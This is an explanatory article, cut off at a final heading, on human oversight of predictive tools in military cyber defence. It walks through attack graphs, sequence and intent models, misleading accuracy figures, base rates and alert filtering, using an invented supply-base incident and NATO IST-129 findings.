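# Human Oversight of Predictive Tools in Military Cyber Defence, and the Displays Operators Need

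## What is predicted in military cyber defence, and who uses the predictions?

Predictive decision support in cyber defence is software that estimates an attacker's likely next actions and presents them, sometimes with a recommended response, to a person who decides what to do. It uses records of earlier attacks, catalogues of known software weaknesses and live data from the defended network. Armed forces want it so that defenders can act before an intruder reaches their goal. The estimates can be wrong and often leave little time to respond, so military researchers are asking how people can check them and what information a display needs to show.

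In an invented incident, a sergeant in a security operations centre notices, shortly after two in the morning, a login to a maintenance laptop at a supply base. The centre is the team and room from which an organisation monitors its network and handles incidents. The intruder has since copied stored passwords from the laptop's memory. A tool on the sergeant's screen gives a 70 per cent probability that the intruder will use one of those passwords within forty minutes to enter the server that schedules convoys. Below this, it recommends disconnecting the server.

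The sergeant is the analyst, who judges evidence and predictions. The operator, at the next desk, runs the tools and would carry out the disconnection. A convoy leaves at dawn and its drivers need the schedule, so the two call the duty commander, who weighs the mission and authorises action. The forty minutes are the lead time, the interval between a prediction and the predicted event. Days later, a cyber protection team, a US military unit that temporarily defends a particular network or mission, takes over the search. Its planner has to decide where on the base's network to look first.

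### Four kinds of analysis

The sergeant's screen mixes four kinds of analysis. Descriptive analysis shows that somebody logged in to the laptop, and diagnostic analysis explains how, covering the stolen passwords and the intruder's route. Predictive analysis forecasts the move to the server, and prescriptive analysis recommends the disconnection. Distinguishing them is useful because any one can be wrong while the others are right.

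*An attempt at defining Cyberdefense Situation Awareness*, a paper by Mees and Debatty from the Royal Military Academy in Brussels, points out that an intrusion detection system, a sensor that watches for suspicious activity, identifies only an event that may belong to an attack, not the attack itself. Because such alerts are often uncertain or incorrect, Mees and Debatty want each piece of information to be labelled with its quality, such as how complete and how fresh it is. Errors in an alert carry over into any prediction based on it.

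A recommendation can rest on much weaker evidence than the prediction it is based on. NATO's research group on cyber prediction, IST-129, began by treating the subject as a control problem, in which a system predicts, acts, observes the result and corrects its next prediction. *Approaches to Prediction of Cyber Events* (McCallam, Braun and colleagues, 2019) records that the group struggled to find any cybersecurity work that did this. People predict and then intervene, but they rarely have an explicit model of how the intervention would change what follows. If the operator disconnects the convoy server, the intruder may give up, turn to the backup server or start destroying data, and the 70 per cent figure does not show which is likely.

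Detecting a known attack does not count as prediction, because the attack is already there when software finds it. The software compares what it finds on the network with signatures, the fixed patterns that known attacks leave. The NATO group sorted attackers with a six-level scale from the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. Attackers at the two lowest levels use known exploits (methods of taking advantage of a weakness) against known weaknesses. The group regarded that problem as solved, though the solution was not in use everywhere, and set it aside as "detection as opposed to prediction". It concentrated on level three, in the middle of the scale, where attackers use unfamiliar exploits against known weaknesses. Attackers at the top are mainly states, which can create new weaknesses as well as the means to use them.

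Teodor Sommestad of the Swedish Defence Research Agency, who presented the group's survey of the literature, defined prediction strictly. A prediction has to be a statement about the future, for instance that a given attack will be the next one, or that its probability in the coming year is 17 per cent. An assessment of what is possible does not count. An attack graph is a diagram of the steps by which an attacker could move through a network, each step depending on earlier ones, so it is not a prediction by itself. It shows that a path from the laptop to the convoy server exists, and it becomes part of a prediction once somebody attaches likelihoods to the paths.

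In practice, a single warning can contain both a detection and a prediction. A signature may well have caught the password theft on the laptop, and the prediction about the server starts from that detection. If the screen shows the sergeant which part is which, she has good reason to trust the detection more than the prediction.

Predictions also differ in their subject. Some concern the next technique in a single intrusion. Others concern the use of a known weakness in a way nobody has yet seen, which was the NATO group's main interest. Riedel and Runge (2025) explore whether methods for forecasting armed conflict can also forecast how often politically motivated or state-sponsored cyber attacks occur. Such a forecast may help a ministry decide how many analysts to train, but it does not help the sergeant, who has forty minutes and one server to worry about.

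### Who uses a prediction, and what for

The most detailed published account of who works with such a tool comes from the United States. *Simulated Cyber Analyst for Network Vulnerability Assessment* (Wang, Karpurapu and Holder, 2022) describes software for the cyber protection teams that support combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations in a region or a field of warfare. Interviews with instructors at the Army's intelligence school shaped the design. The software does the legwork of a junior analyst, while a human senior analyst asks it further questions and then briefs the result up the chain of command.

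Analysts mainly need to know whether a prediction is true and what it is based on. Sommestad argued that a system administrator who receives a prediction will probably also want a causal explanation, to judge whether the prediction is reasonable. Wang and colleagues drafted an explanation for their tool that named the suspected attacker and listed the eleven techniques that had led the software to that group. It was accurate, but they thought novices would struggle to follow it. They chose instead to show the closest matches among known attacker groups, with a confidence score for each, which lets analysts compare several suspects.

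An operator needs to know which machine is involved, what action to take, how much work it will require and what will stop working. In the American design, clicking on a machine opens a window showing the number and severity of its weaknesses, the estimated impact, the likely follow-up attack and the person-hours a repair would take.

The planner of a cyber protection team works further ahead. The planner first identifies the systems a mission depends on, which the US military calls mission-relevant cyber terrain, and then judges where an adversary is likely to go on that terrain and where the team should monitor or harden it. Planners have limited resources, and Wang and colleagues built this constraint into their test environment, which has three simulated networks of ten or eleven machines and too few person-hours to repair them all. The participant, acting as senior analyst, allocates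 the hours, and the software then shows which machines were successfully attacked and how far the damage spread.

Commanders ask whether the predicted attack threatens the mission and what it would take to prevent it. Network data alone cannot answer these questions. Someone also has to know, for example, that a server schedules convoys and that one leaves at dawn. Mees and Debatty note that the classification level of a document or system gives only a coarse first estimate of its value, which staff still have to relate to the current mission. The NATO group aimed to produce alerts about mission impact for both "operators and commanders", though an alert that helps one may be nearly useless to the other.

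The American study records what designers and instructors believe these people need. Real incident reports were too sensitive to use, so Wang and colleagues generated artificial ones in the format of US military reports, with random changes to imitate attackers who vary their habits. No user had tried the system when they published, and they planned to run experiments with people next.

Users also work at different levels of the organisation. The US military has traditionally organised computer network defence in three tiers. Tier three consists of the local staff who run and monitor the network of a single base or unit. Tier two consists of centres that serve a region or a single service, such as the Army, and provide monitoring and incident response for many local networks. At tier one, US Cyber Command directs the defence of the military's networks worldwide. Lower tiers report incidents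 to higher tiers, which send back warnings and orders.

Each level uses the same prediction to answer different questions. Local staff at the supply base want to know about the convoy server. A tier-two centre that has seen the same password theft at two other bases can ask which base is next, which the sergeant lacks the data to do. Tier one has to judge whether someone is mounting a campaign against military logistics, and whether to warn every command. Local staff know best whether a login is odd, but the levels above them hold the data for comparison and much of the authority. A cyber protection team doesn't fit this arrangement, because it comes from outside to defend a network it may never have seen.

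### Situation awareness, and the person's place in the loop

All these people are trying to achieve what military writers call situation awareness. The standard definition is by Mica Endsley, whose early work was on aircraft pilots. It has three levels, each dependent on the one before. They are perceiving what is present, understanding what it means, and projecting what comes next. The sergeant perceives a login and copied passwords, understands that an intruder is collecting access, and projects a move to a more valuable machine.

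A prediction tool supplies a projection, but the analyst still has to take it in and understand it before it is useful. An analyst who accepts a machine's projection (the third level of situational awareness) without having reached comprehension (the second) has little situational awareness. Software is still hard to do without at the lower levels. Mees and Debatty cite a finding from Locked Shields 2012, a NATO cyber defence exercise, that people cannot process the mass of events a real network produces without intelligent software.

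The two also distinguish situation awareness, the understanding that staff form by interpreting information in light of the mission, from the operational picture, the display that gives them the information. When several commands share an identical display, it is called a common operational picture. Command posts moved from paper maps and acetate overlays to computer displays in the 1990s, but those displays were developed around physical forces, while security operations centres know a great deal about networks and little about the operations that depend on them. In the invented incident, the tool could show the sergeant the server but not the convoy, while the duty commander could see the convoy but not the server.

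Two phrases describe how much control the person keeps. With a human in the loop, the tool takes no action until a person approves, so the convoy server stays connected until the commander agrees to disconnect it. With a human on the loop, the tool acts and a person can intervene, so it would disconnect the server and the sergeant could reverse that. The difference matters when the person is slow, busy or asleep. An attack may succeed in the first arrangement because nobody approved a response, while the convoy may lose its schedule in the second because nobody stopped one. The same tool can use both, blocking a suspicious outside address on its own but waiting for permission before acting on a server. Researchers have also defined finer scales of automation between the two.

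People do not always use "in the loop" and "on the loop" so strictly. At the NATO group's 2017 meeting, Robert Bonneau of the US Air Force's research office proposed moving the analyst from the middle of the information loop to a position on it. He was talking about processing data, where the move carries less risk than it does in choosing a response.

### Where the question about the human comes from

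NATO's Research Task Group IST-129, *Predictive Analysis of Adversarial Cyber Operations*, belonged to the alliance's Science and Technology Organization, through which member states pool defence research. A NATO panel approved the activity in 2013, and the final report (NATO, 2021) covers work from 1 October 2015 to 30 April 2019. NATO first issued the report through the US Army Research Laboratory and published its own edition in October 2022. Dennis McCallam of the defence company Northrop Grumman chaired the group. Nine member nations sponsored the work, which used only unclassified, open sources.

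The group's three objectives were to describe the state of research, draw up a roadmap for methods and tools, and write a technical report for NATO. It looked for automated methods that would predict an adversary's next actions, but found few. Chagoya (2018) reported in *NATO Board Evaluates Predictive Tools for Network Defense* that by June 2018, when the group met at the US Naval Postgraduate School, McCallam was saying it had reviewed hundreds of papers and discovered "precious little". The search also gave the group the impression that network defence was far too reactive.

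The group took up the role of human operators gradually. It held a specialist meeting at a military academy in Sibiu, Romania, in October 2017, and the report by McCallam and colleagues shows the topic coming up in passing during discussions about algorithms. One working group considered attackers who create vulnerabilities themselves, about whom there is little past data to learn from. Some of its members spoke of keeping human analysts in the loop in such cases, and thought that better visualisation of the data might help them. Another working group passed on a recommendation from an earlier NATO workshop that the alliance should work towards common symbols, vocabulary and standards for cyber operations.

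In its final report, the group also asked what role humans have in predicting adversarial cyber operations, and which visualisations and symbols still need to be developed. It considered the combination of prediction and visualisation promising. The 2017 discussions suggest why, since the committee had concluded that no single algorithm would be enough and that certainty, in either direction, was probably out of reach. Someone would have to weigh several uncertain outputs quickly and explain the result to a commander. A good display could shorten that work, and agreed symbols would let another nation's headquarters read the same warning.

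The committee also thought that a rule attributed to Colin Powell, the former US general and secretary of state, mattered for prediction. Under this rule, an intelligence officer should say what he knows, then what he does not know, then what he thinks, and always keep the three apart. The sergeant's screen breaks that rule by putting the detected login, the 70 per cent figure and the recommended response in one message. The group left open whether a better screen would lead to better decisions, because none of its three objectives called for an experiment with operators.

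## How does a machine predict an attacker's next move?

The 70 per cent on the sergeant's screen could come from several kinds of calculation. Some software uses a map of the network, some uses the order in which earlier intruders took their steps, and some uses a guess at what this intruder wants. In the past few years researchers have also trained neural networks and language models to predict the next step. These methods need different data and fail for different reasons, so it helps an analyst to know which one produced the number.

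Many prediction tools describe attacks using ATT&CK, a catalogue of how attackers have behaved in real intrusions, published by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. The catalogue sorts behaviour by tactic, the attacker's aim at that moment, and by technique, the way of achieving it. In the invented incident at the supply base, the tactic is to obtain credentials and the technique is to copy passwords from a laptop's memory. A tool that predicts "the next technique" usually picks an entry from this catalogue. Raw logs must first be translated into catalogue entries, a task that *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK* (2026) addresses. Existing detection rules cover only a fraction of the techniques, and any step they don't cover is missing from the record the software uses to make predictions.

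### Attack graphs with probabilities

An attack graph starts from an inventory of the network: the machines, the connections and accounts that link them, and the known weaknesses of each. Software uses this inventory to work out which steps an attacker could take, and joins the steps that depend on one another. Someone then has to give each step a probability.

Take a server that holds a base's fuel records, with two routes leading to it and invented numbers throughout. On the password route, the attacker steals a password with probability 0.6 and then uses it to get into the server with probability 0.5. On the service route, the attacker exploits an unpatched service on a neighbouring machine with probability 0.4 and moves from there to the server with probability 0.7. Multiplying along each route gives:

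- password route: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30
- service route: 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28

If the two routes are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.70 × 0.72 = 0.504, so the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.504, or about 0.50. Adding their chances of success would double-count the cases in which both work.

Now an alert confirms the password theft. The probability of that step becomes 1, which raises the password route from 0.30 to 0.50. The chance that both routes fail is now 0.50 × 0.72 = 0.36, so the chance that the attacker reaches the server rises to 0.64. An analyst would see the server's figure change and the password route stand out as the reason. The graph also helps the operator choose a response. Resetting the stolen password closes that route and lowers the server's figure to 0.28, while patching the service lowers it only to 0.50. Both figures assume that the attacker doesn't try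 harder on the remaining route.

The calculation relies on the two routes being independent, meaning that success on one does not change the probability of success on the other. This is rarely true of intrusions, because the same people are behind both attempts. Suppose that half of the attackers who get this far are skilled. Skilled attackers steal the password with probability 0.9 and exploit the service with probability 0.7, while unskilled attackers do so with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1. The averages are still 0.6 and 0.4, so an analyst who checked every step in the graph would find nothing wrong. But a skilled attacker reaches the server with probability 0.72 and an unskilled one with probability 0.21, which averages 0.46 instead of 0.50.

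Confirming the theft makes a bigger difference. It opens the password route, as before, and is also evidence of skill. The probability that the attacker is skilled rises from 0.5 to 0.75 (0.9 × 0.5 ÷ 0.6). The chance of exploiting the service then rises from 0.4 to 0.55, although nobody has touched the service, and the chance of reaching the server becomes 0.69. Assuming independence therefore made the danger look slightly too high before the alert and too low after it, when the operator had to act. A shared firewall, or one overworked administrator looking after both machines, would link the routes in a similar way.

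If the analyst knows nothing about how the routes relate, the first figure could be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.58. It is 0.30 if the service route works only when the password route does, and 0.58 if the two never both work, for instance because the attacker commits to one and drops the other.

The step probabilities are the weakest input. For software weaknesses, one public source is the Exploit Prediction Scoring System. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) describes it as a model that uses a weakness's severity score and records of real exploitation to estimate the probability that someone will exploit it within a set period. That estimate covers exploitation anywhere in the world, and the chance on one supply base's server may be very different. Password theft has no comparable score, so an expert normally has to guess its probability. The graph can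 give a probability of 0.64 for the fuel server, but it doesn't model time, so the forty minutes on the sergeant's screen would have to come from another method.

NATO researchers disagreed about how much to expect of attack graphs. McCallam and colleagues report that the committee at the 2017 meeting in Sibiu thought graphs drawn from known weaknesses might capture all or most of the possible paths. In the same year, a separate NATO team, Lange, Kott and colleagues (2017), advised governments in *Recommendations for Model-Driven Paradigms for Integrated Approaches to Cyber Defense* to minimise investment in attack graphs and put the money into other kinds of modelling. They wanted simulations detailed enough to show what each hostile step would leave behind in system logs and network traffic, and how likely the step was to fail or be noticed by defenders. This is a reasonable request, because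 analysts need to know what to look for in order to check a prediction, and a graph may show only that a step is possible.

### Extrapolating from earlier steps

Sequence models predict an attacker's next step from the order of the alerts or techniques seen so far and from records of earlier attacks. They often need no map of the network. The simplest is a Markov chain, in which the probability of the next step depends only on the present one. If attackers in the records moved to another machine after 60 of 100 password thefts, the model gives that move a probability of 0.6. A variable-order Markov model uses more of the preceding steps where the records contain enough examples to make this worthwhile. *Operationalizing Cybersecurity Governance for Mitigation Planning with Attack-Path Modeling and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds one from past attacks written out as ATT&CK techniques.

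Defenders have to infer what the attacker is doing from alerts, so many systems use a hidden Markov model. The model uses the alerts to estimate the current stage of the attack, then predicts the next one. For example, it might put the probability of password theft at 0.8 and of movement between machines at 0.2. The table below gives invented probabilities for what follows each stage.

| Present stage | Next: password theft | Next: movement | Next: data theft |
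|---|---|---|---|
| Password theft | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Movement | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Data theft | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Movement comes next with probability 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.58, and data theft with 0.16. Repeating the calculation for the following step gives 0.45 for movement and 0.42 for data theft. Movement is clearly more likely in the first step, but one step later the two are almost equally likely, and small errors in the table would be enough to reverse their order.

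*PARD-SSM* (2026) uses this calculation and specifies the record an analyst would receive. The record contains the time of the alert, a probability for every stage, the most likely current stage, the most likely next stage and a measure of the model's uncertainty. This separates the estimate of the present from the forecast, which the sergeant's screen did not do. But the software divides network traffic into one-second windows, so a forecast one step ahead may reach only seconds into the future.

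Recent systems add neural networks to the hidden Markov model. Tijjani, Ghita and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Recurrent Hidden Markov Learning Framework for Multi-Stage Advanced Persistent Threat Prediction*, use fourteen kinds of alert, such as a spear-phishing email or an unusual administrator login, across five steps from first entry to the removal of data. Their software groups alerts that seem to belong to the same attack. A neural network rates how well the group fits each stage, and the hidden Markov model supplies the usual order of the stages. A modified search procedure finds the most likely sequence even when some alerts are missing. The analyst would get the likely present stage, several candidates for the next one and the probable path, all updated as alerts arrive. The combination clearly beat a hidden Markov model alone once it had four or more observations. In an attack with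 only five steps that raise alerts, the fourth observation may come late.

Other sequence models forecast time instead of steps. For *Predicting Adversarial Cyber-Intrusion Stages Using Autoregressive Neural Networks*, Rege, Obradovic and colleagues (2018) recorded minute by minute what the attacking team did at two American training exercises, lasting eight and five hours. They assigned each event to one of twelve stages. Their networks forecast the whole team's total time on each stage, in minutes, for the next minute or over several steps.

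Two results from Rege and colleagues are relevant to sequence models in general. First, a network that predicts one stage of an attack can use a second stage as an extra input. In the eight-hour exercise, the mean squared error was 0.040 when that input was the most closely correlated stage and 0.058 when it was the preceding stage in the standard order. Attackers apparently don't work through the stages as neatly as the diagrams suggest. Second, forecasting several steps ahead did not increase the error in the eight-hour exercise, but in the five-hour one it nearly tripled the basic network's error, from 0.076 to 0.211, mostly because of one stage, the initial intrusion. One team had ten members, who were system administrators, control engineers and IT specialists on a training course, and the other had four. Rege and colleagues caution that two cases cannot represent the range of real adversaries.

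### Inferring what the attacker wants

A defender who knows an intruder's goal can rule out many of the possible next moves. Eugene Santos of Dartmouth College, who gave the keynote at Sibiu, defined adversarial intent as the sum of goals, beliefs, actions and commitment. His models represent what the adversary is trying to do, why, and how. They use Bayesian networks, diagrams in which each item's probability depends on the items that influence it. Given observed actions and a description of how adversaries with different goals would behave, the models calculate a probability for each goal, from which the likely next actions follow.

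Suppose the sergeant's intruder wants either to disrupt convoys or to copy personnel records, and staff start with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. The intruder then looks up the address of the convoy server. Staff judge that a disrupter would do this with probability 0.8 and a record thief with probability 0.2. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the intruder wants to disrupt convoys rises from 0.3 to 0.63. If a disrupter would attack the convoy server next with probability 0.9 and a thief with probability 0.1, the forecast probability of an attack on that server rises from 0.34 to 0.61. The analyst would see the two goals, the observation that changed their probabilities and the resulting forecast. This is close to the causal explanation that Sommestad expected a system administrator to want.

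The probabilities have to reflect the adversary's outlook, but defenders easily substitute their own. Santos illustrated this with a simulation, based on a scenario from Nellis Air Force Base, that compared an aggressive enemy commander with a passive one. The passive commander did more damage because shutting forces down made them harder to target and saved ammunition, while the aggressive commander ran out. An analyst who assumed the aggressive commander was more dangerous would have made the wrong forecast.

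Another difficulty in network defence is that nearly every intruder steals passwords, whatever their goal, so that step barely changes the probabilities of the goals. The evidence that separates the goals tends to come late, when defenders have less time to use it. An attacker who expects defenders to reason about intent can also stage an action, such as the address lookup, to mislead them. Santos applied the method mostly outside cyber defence, including to air operations and a group of Somali pirates. The Sibiu committee thought the approach could greatly benefit cyber defence, but nobody had shown it working there.

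### The position in 2019 and the work since

NATO's prediction group, IST-129, accepted only solutions that were developed explicitly to predict adversarial cyber operations and described in a reviewed paper. It found 35 related papers through systematic searches, ad hoc searches and the reference lists of relevant papers. Roughly 7 to 15 of them met the criteria, and the imprecise count suggests that the criteria were hard to apply. The group also contacted more than 100 companies, but most felt that their technology was not mature enough.

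McCallam and colleagues report that few of the qualifying papers started from how fast a defender must respond or how much confidence a decision requires, and that the papers hardly discussed whether an attacker might deceive the prediction software. Matching against known patterns, as antivirus software does, was common, and general models were rare. The papers described ways to recognise plans by comparing observed steps with a library of known plans, but none modelled an adversary's intentions.

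The committee also drew a distinction that still helps in judging claims about prediction. After a presentation on statistical simulation methods, it concluded that software could forecast whether events specified in advance would happen, but could not identify the next event by itself. In the first case, the options are already listed, such as four servers that the intruder could attack, and the software gives each a probability. In the second, the software has to identify an event that may not have been listed. All the methods described so far rank fixed options, such as the routes drawn in an attack graph or the stages defined in a hidden Markov model.

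Since the group's work ended in 2019, researchers have published many more systems, and the lists of options have become longer and more standardised. *Operationalizing Cybersecurity Governance* summarises work by Kuwano and colleagues, who borrowed the method that online shops use to recommend products. They treat attacker groups as customers and ATT&CK techniques as items. If an intruder has used five techniques that a known group also favours, the software lists that group's other techniques as likely next steps. *KillChainGraph* (Singh, Dhanraj and Huang, 2025) divides the ATT&CK techniques among seven phases of an attack, trains several models for each phase and combines their predictions. A diagram of links between phases then shows how an attacker might move from one technique to another.

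Some published scores look excellent and others modest. The table gives three. F1 runs from 0 to 1, or 0 to 100 per cent. It is high only when the software finds most cases of a category and is usually right when it names that category.

| Work | What the software estimates | Test data | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tijjani and colleagues | Attack stage, with likely next stages | Synthetic alerts | Up to 98.8–100% accuracy |
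| Singh and colleagues | Technique, within each phase | Datasets built from the ATT&CK catalogue | F1 of 97.5–99.8% |
| Wang and Stadler | Present attack stage | Four recordings of one multi-stage attack | 87% accuracy, F1 of 0.53 |

The lowest scores come from the most lifelike data in the table. Wang and Stadler (2025), in *A Modular Framework for Rapidly Building Intrusion Predictors*, trained their software on four scenarios from a public dataset and tested it on the other four. All eight scenarios have the same nine stages in the same order but different background traffic. The software estimates which stage an attack has reached now, which Sommestad's definition of prediction excludes. Wang and Stadler call this prediction because the output is a probability. A commander who reads "87 per cent accurate intrusion prediction" could easily take it for a forecast.

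Language models are used both to prepare for forecasting and to make the forecasts. *Operationalizing Cybersecurity Governance* uses them to score large parts of the ATT&CK catalogue and to profile adversaries by capability, cost and impact, while its Markov model handles the sequence of techniques. Among the current methods of threat intelligence, *Uncovering Vulnerabilities* lists asking a language model which techniques an attacker is likely to use next. The model takes text, such as an incident report with the techniques seen so far, and produces text, so the analyst may get an argument along with the forecast. Defenders can use the answer to write detection rules for steps the campaign has not yet reached.

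A language model's fluent explanation can hide a basic factual mistake. *AttackSeqBench* (2025) tests how well language models understand sequences of attack steps. OpenAI's GPT-4o once explained at length why an intruder would trick a legitimate program into running a backdoor, then assigned that technique to the wrong tactic. Models also did worse on tactics at the beginning and end of an attack, such as reconnaissance and the final damage, which seldom appear in the records. This weakness matters because early warning depends on the first tactics and the commander cares most about the last. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and much stronger models have since replaced it, so the size of the error is probably out of date. But a shortage of examples may explain the error, and that is harder to fix.

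That shortage stems from the one the NATO group complained of. The best recordings of multi-week attacks on realistic networks come from exercises run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. *Learning the APT Kill Chain* (2026) describes two of them. The Transparent Computing data include a record of the attackers' actions, arranged by ATT&CK stage, so researchers can check a model's answers. The larger OpTC set holds about 8.7 billion events from hundreds of machines. It lacks stage labels, so a model can learn from it what network activity looks like but not which stage that activity belongs to. The number of methods has grown considerably since 2019, but there is still little evidence that they can forecast a real adversary's next move.

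### Why capable attackers are harder to predict

The NATO group's six threat levels form three bands, according to whether defenders know of the weakness and whether they know the exploit.

| Levels | Weakness | Exploit | What a prediction can draw on |
|---|---|---|---|
| I and II | Known | Known | Signatures, which make this detection |
| III and IV | Known | Unknown | A map of known weaknesses and records of similar attacks |
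| V and VI | Unknown | Unknown | Very few past examples |

Each step up the table costs the attacker more money and takes something away from the defender. The loss is clearest in an attack graph, which contains only the weaknesses that somebody has entered. Suppose the fuel server has a third route, through a flaw only the attacker knows, and that this route independently gives a 0.3 chance of reaching the server before any alert. The real chance across all the routes is then 0.65, but the graph still gives 0.50, and the analyst would see no sign on the screen that a route is missing.

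Models that learn from records have a different problem, because attackers in the top band are few and leave little evidence. The Sibiu working group on types of prediction expected data on them to be scarce and incomplete, and thought that more capable attackers also behave less predictably. Tijjani and colleagues describe a contingency plan as the key characteristic of an advanced persistent threat, the usual name for a well-resourced intruder who stays hidden for a long time. If such attackers believe that the defender can contain the main attack, they switch to another. A sequence model trained on uninterrupted attacks has no examples of that switch.

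A capable attacker may also target the prediction software. An attacker with a copy could test actions until they found some that the software ignores, or feed it false signs that draw the defenders to the wrong part of the network. The working group therefore wanted researchers to develop the prediction process and its protection together.

Another working group at Sibiu suggested that prediction may work against a new technical exploit but would work less well against a new way of operating. An intruder who takes over a machine through an unknown flaw may then steal passwords and look for a valuable server, as others have done, and a model of those habits can still predict these later steps correctly. But a model that ranks the entries of a catalogue cannot predict an action that the catalogue doesn't list.

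The committee went further and compared cyber incidents to lottery draws, in which past numbers don't help predict the next. The comparison suits separate incidents by unrelated attackers better than steps within one intrusion, where later steps depend on earlier ones. For example, an intruder can't use a password before stealing it. Attack graphs and sequence models use this dependence to predict the next step.

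Analysts seldom know at first which kind of attacker they face. The committee found it hard to assign an attacker to a level early in an analysis, and it expected each band to need its own methods. The sergeant therefore has to decide how far to trust a forecast before she knows whether the software can predict this kind of intruder.

### Why published accuracy can flatter a method

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, and it can be high even when software has learned very little. In an invented recording where 85 per cent of the seconds are normal and the rest belong to eight stages of an attack, software that labels every second "normal" is 85 per cent accurate but never detects the attack. Its average F1 over the nine categories, which gives rare stages the same weight as common ones, is only 0.10. The gap between the two scores is smaller in Wang and Stadler's results.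 With alerts from a single monitoring tool, their predictor reached an accuracy of 0.84 and an F1 of 0.31. Adding a second tool raised accuracy only to 0.87 but raised F1 to 0.53, so the extra data helped mainly with the rarer stages.

Test data with too many attacks cause the opposite distortion. *PARD-SSM* and Wang and Stadler both use CICIDS2017, a public dataset with fifteen attack scenarios in five days, which few real networks would see in a week. A false alarm rate that looks tolerable on such data can overwhelm analysts on a network where hostile events are extremely rare, because far more harmless events might set off an alarm.

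Tijjani and colleagues generated synthetic alerts because public recordings of realistic, labelled campaigns are scarce, and they built the data from logical and temporal relationships between alerts. A model that scores close to 100 per cent on such data has recovered those relationships, but real intruders may not follow them. Singh and colleagues' scores need similar caution, since a catalogue's written descriptions of techniques are tidier than the fragments an intrusion leaves in a log.

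Some tests also train the model on events that happened after the moment it has to forecast. Rege and colleagues divided the minutes of each exercise at random into training and test sets. When their network forecast what the attackers would do at 7.41, it had probably trained on what they did at 7.42, which would be impossible in a real intrusion. Neighbouring minutes resemble one another, so this kind of split tends to make forecasts look better than they would be in use. Language models can have the same advantage, though it is harder to spot. Their training text may include reports that investigators wrote after a well-known attack, in which case a test on that attack measures recall as well as prediction.

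Splitting the data by date avoids this and is not difficult. Greg Shearer and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory, whose work McCallam and colleagues summarise, trained software on one month of alerts from an organisation's network. They then tested how well it picked out the alerts that led to incident reports over the following four months. False positives fell by 99 per cent, and the software lost fewer than 10 per cent of the true positives. Sorting alerts that have already arrived is easier than forecasting an attacker's next step, but a forecasting tool could be tested the same way, by training it on past data and then, without updating it, counting its correct predictions over the following months.

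## How can an analyst tell that a prediction is wrong?

When the 70 per cent warning about the convoy server appears, the sergeant cannot check it against events, because the intruder has not moved yet. Even a quiet night would not prove the warning wrong, because three in ten well-judged 70 per cent warnings should be followed by no attack. She can learn more from the tool's record over hundreds of earlier warnings and from the evidence behind this one. Keeping an accurate record is difficult, because attacks are rare, defenders act on warnings and attackers change their habits.

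### Why most warnings about rare attacks are false

Each judgement the tool makes has one of four outcomes. A true positive is a warning followed by an attack, and a false positive is a warning with no attack. A false negative is an attack without a warning, and a true negative is the absence of both.

Suppose a tool predicts each evening which of the 50,000 user accounts on a defence network intruders will misuse the next day, and they actually misuse ten. The tool warns about nine of those ten and wrongly warns about 1 per cent of the rest, which would be a very good result.

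| | Misuse follows | No misuse follows |
|---|---|---|
| Tool warns | 9 true positives | 500 false positives |
| Tool is silent | 1 false negative | 49,490 true negatives |

Precision, the share of warnings that turn out to be right, is 9 ÷ 509, or 1.8 per cent. An analyst who opens a warning has about one chance in 57 of finding an intruder. The reason is the base rate, the share of all cases that are truly hostile before any tool has judged them. Here it is ten in 50,000, so the tool's small error rate applies to nearly 50,000 harmless accounts and its high success rate to only ten hostile ones. In general:

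precision = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false alarm rate)

Even if the tool caught all ten, precision would rise only to 2 per cent. For half the warnings to be right, it could warn about no more than nine harmless accounts, or about one in 5,500.

The same tool is right about 99 per cent of the accounts, and an analyst who hears that figure may expect nearly every warning to be right. This mistake is the base-rate fallacy, which the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson described for intrusion detection more than twenty years ago. In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) say it is still a main cause of alert fatigue, the loss of attention that follows a long run of false alarms. They cite measurements from one large operational centre, where only about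 0.01 per cent of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. The share may be much larger on a military network in wartime, but its staff would have to count the real attacks to know.

### What an alert filter removes

The usual response to false positives is to put a second layer of software between the alerts and the analysts. The filter that Shearer and colleagues presented at the NATO meeting in 2017 is an early military example. After a month of training, it removed 99 per cent of the false positives and fewer than 10 per cent of the true positives.

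A hypothetical example shows what those percentages could mean. A centre receives 10,000 alerts in a day, of which 20 are real, each from a different attack, so precision is 0.2 per cent. A filter removes 99 per cent of the false alerts and 10 per cent of the real ones, leaving about 100 false alerts and 18 real ones. Analysts then have about 118 alerts to read, and precision is about 15 per cent. At ten minutes an alert, reading the day's alerts would take more than 200 analysts working eight-hour shifts without the filter, and two or three with it.

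Two real attacks never reach an analyst. The gain also depends on the base rate, the share of alerts that are real attacks. At the 0.01 per cent that Ndichu and colleagues cite, one alert in the 10,000 would be real. The filter would still leave about 100 false alerts, so precision would stay below 1 per cent.

The NATO committee thought such a filter would free analysts to look for new kinds of attack and follow up leads. It also recognised that somebody has to decide how many real attacks to miss in order to shorten the queue, and it left that question open.

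Newer technology still forces a choice between reducing false alerts and catching more attacks. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports a test in which a language model decided which alerts an analyst should see. For each alert, the model received up to 25 of the events behind it, with background such as the user's role and usual working hours. It closed about 90 per cent of the false alerts, cutting them from 32.7 a day to about three. It also closed between 21 and 31 of the 59 alerts that showed it a real attack. Several alerts can come from one attack, so closing one alert does not always hide the attack, but 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that the detection software had caught disappeared from the queue entirely.

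On the invented day, those rates would leave about 1,000 false alerts and 9 to 13 real ones, a precision of about 1 per cent, against 15 per cent for the older filter. The comparison is rough because the 2026 test covered 114 alerts over a day and a half, and 65 of them were real, a far larger share than an ordinary centre would see. Shearer's software had also learned from past incident reports on the network it was filtering. The two results suggest that how many false alerts a filter removes is a poor guide to how many attacks it misses, so a buyer needs both figures.

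### Finding the attacks that nobody saw

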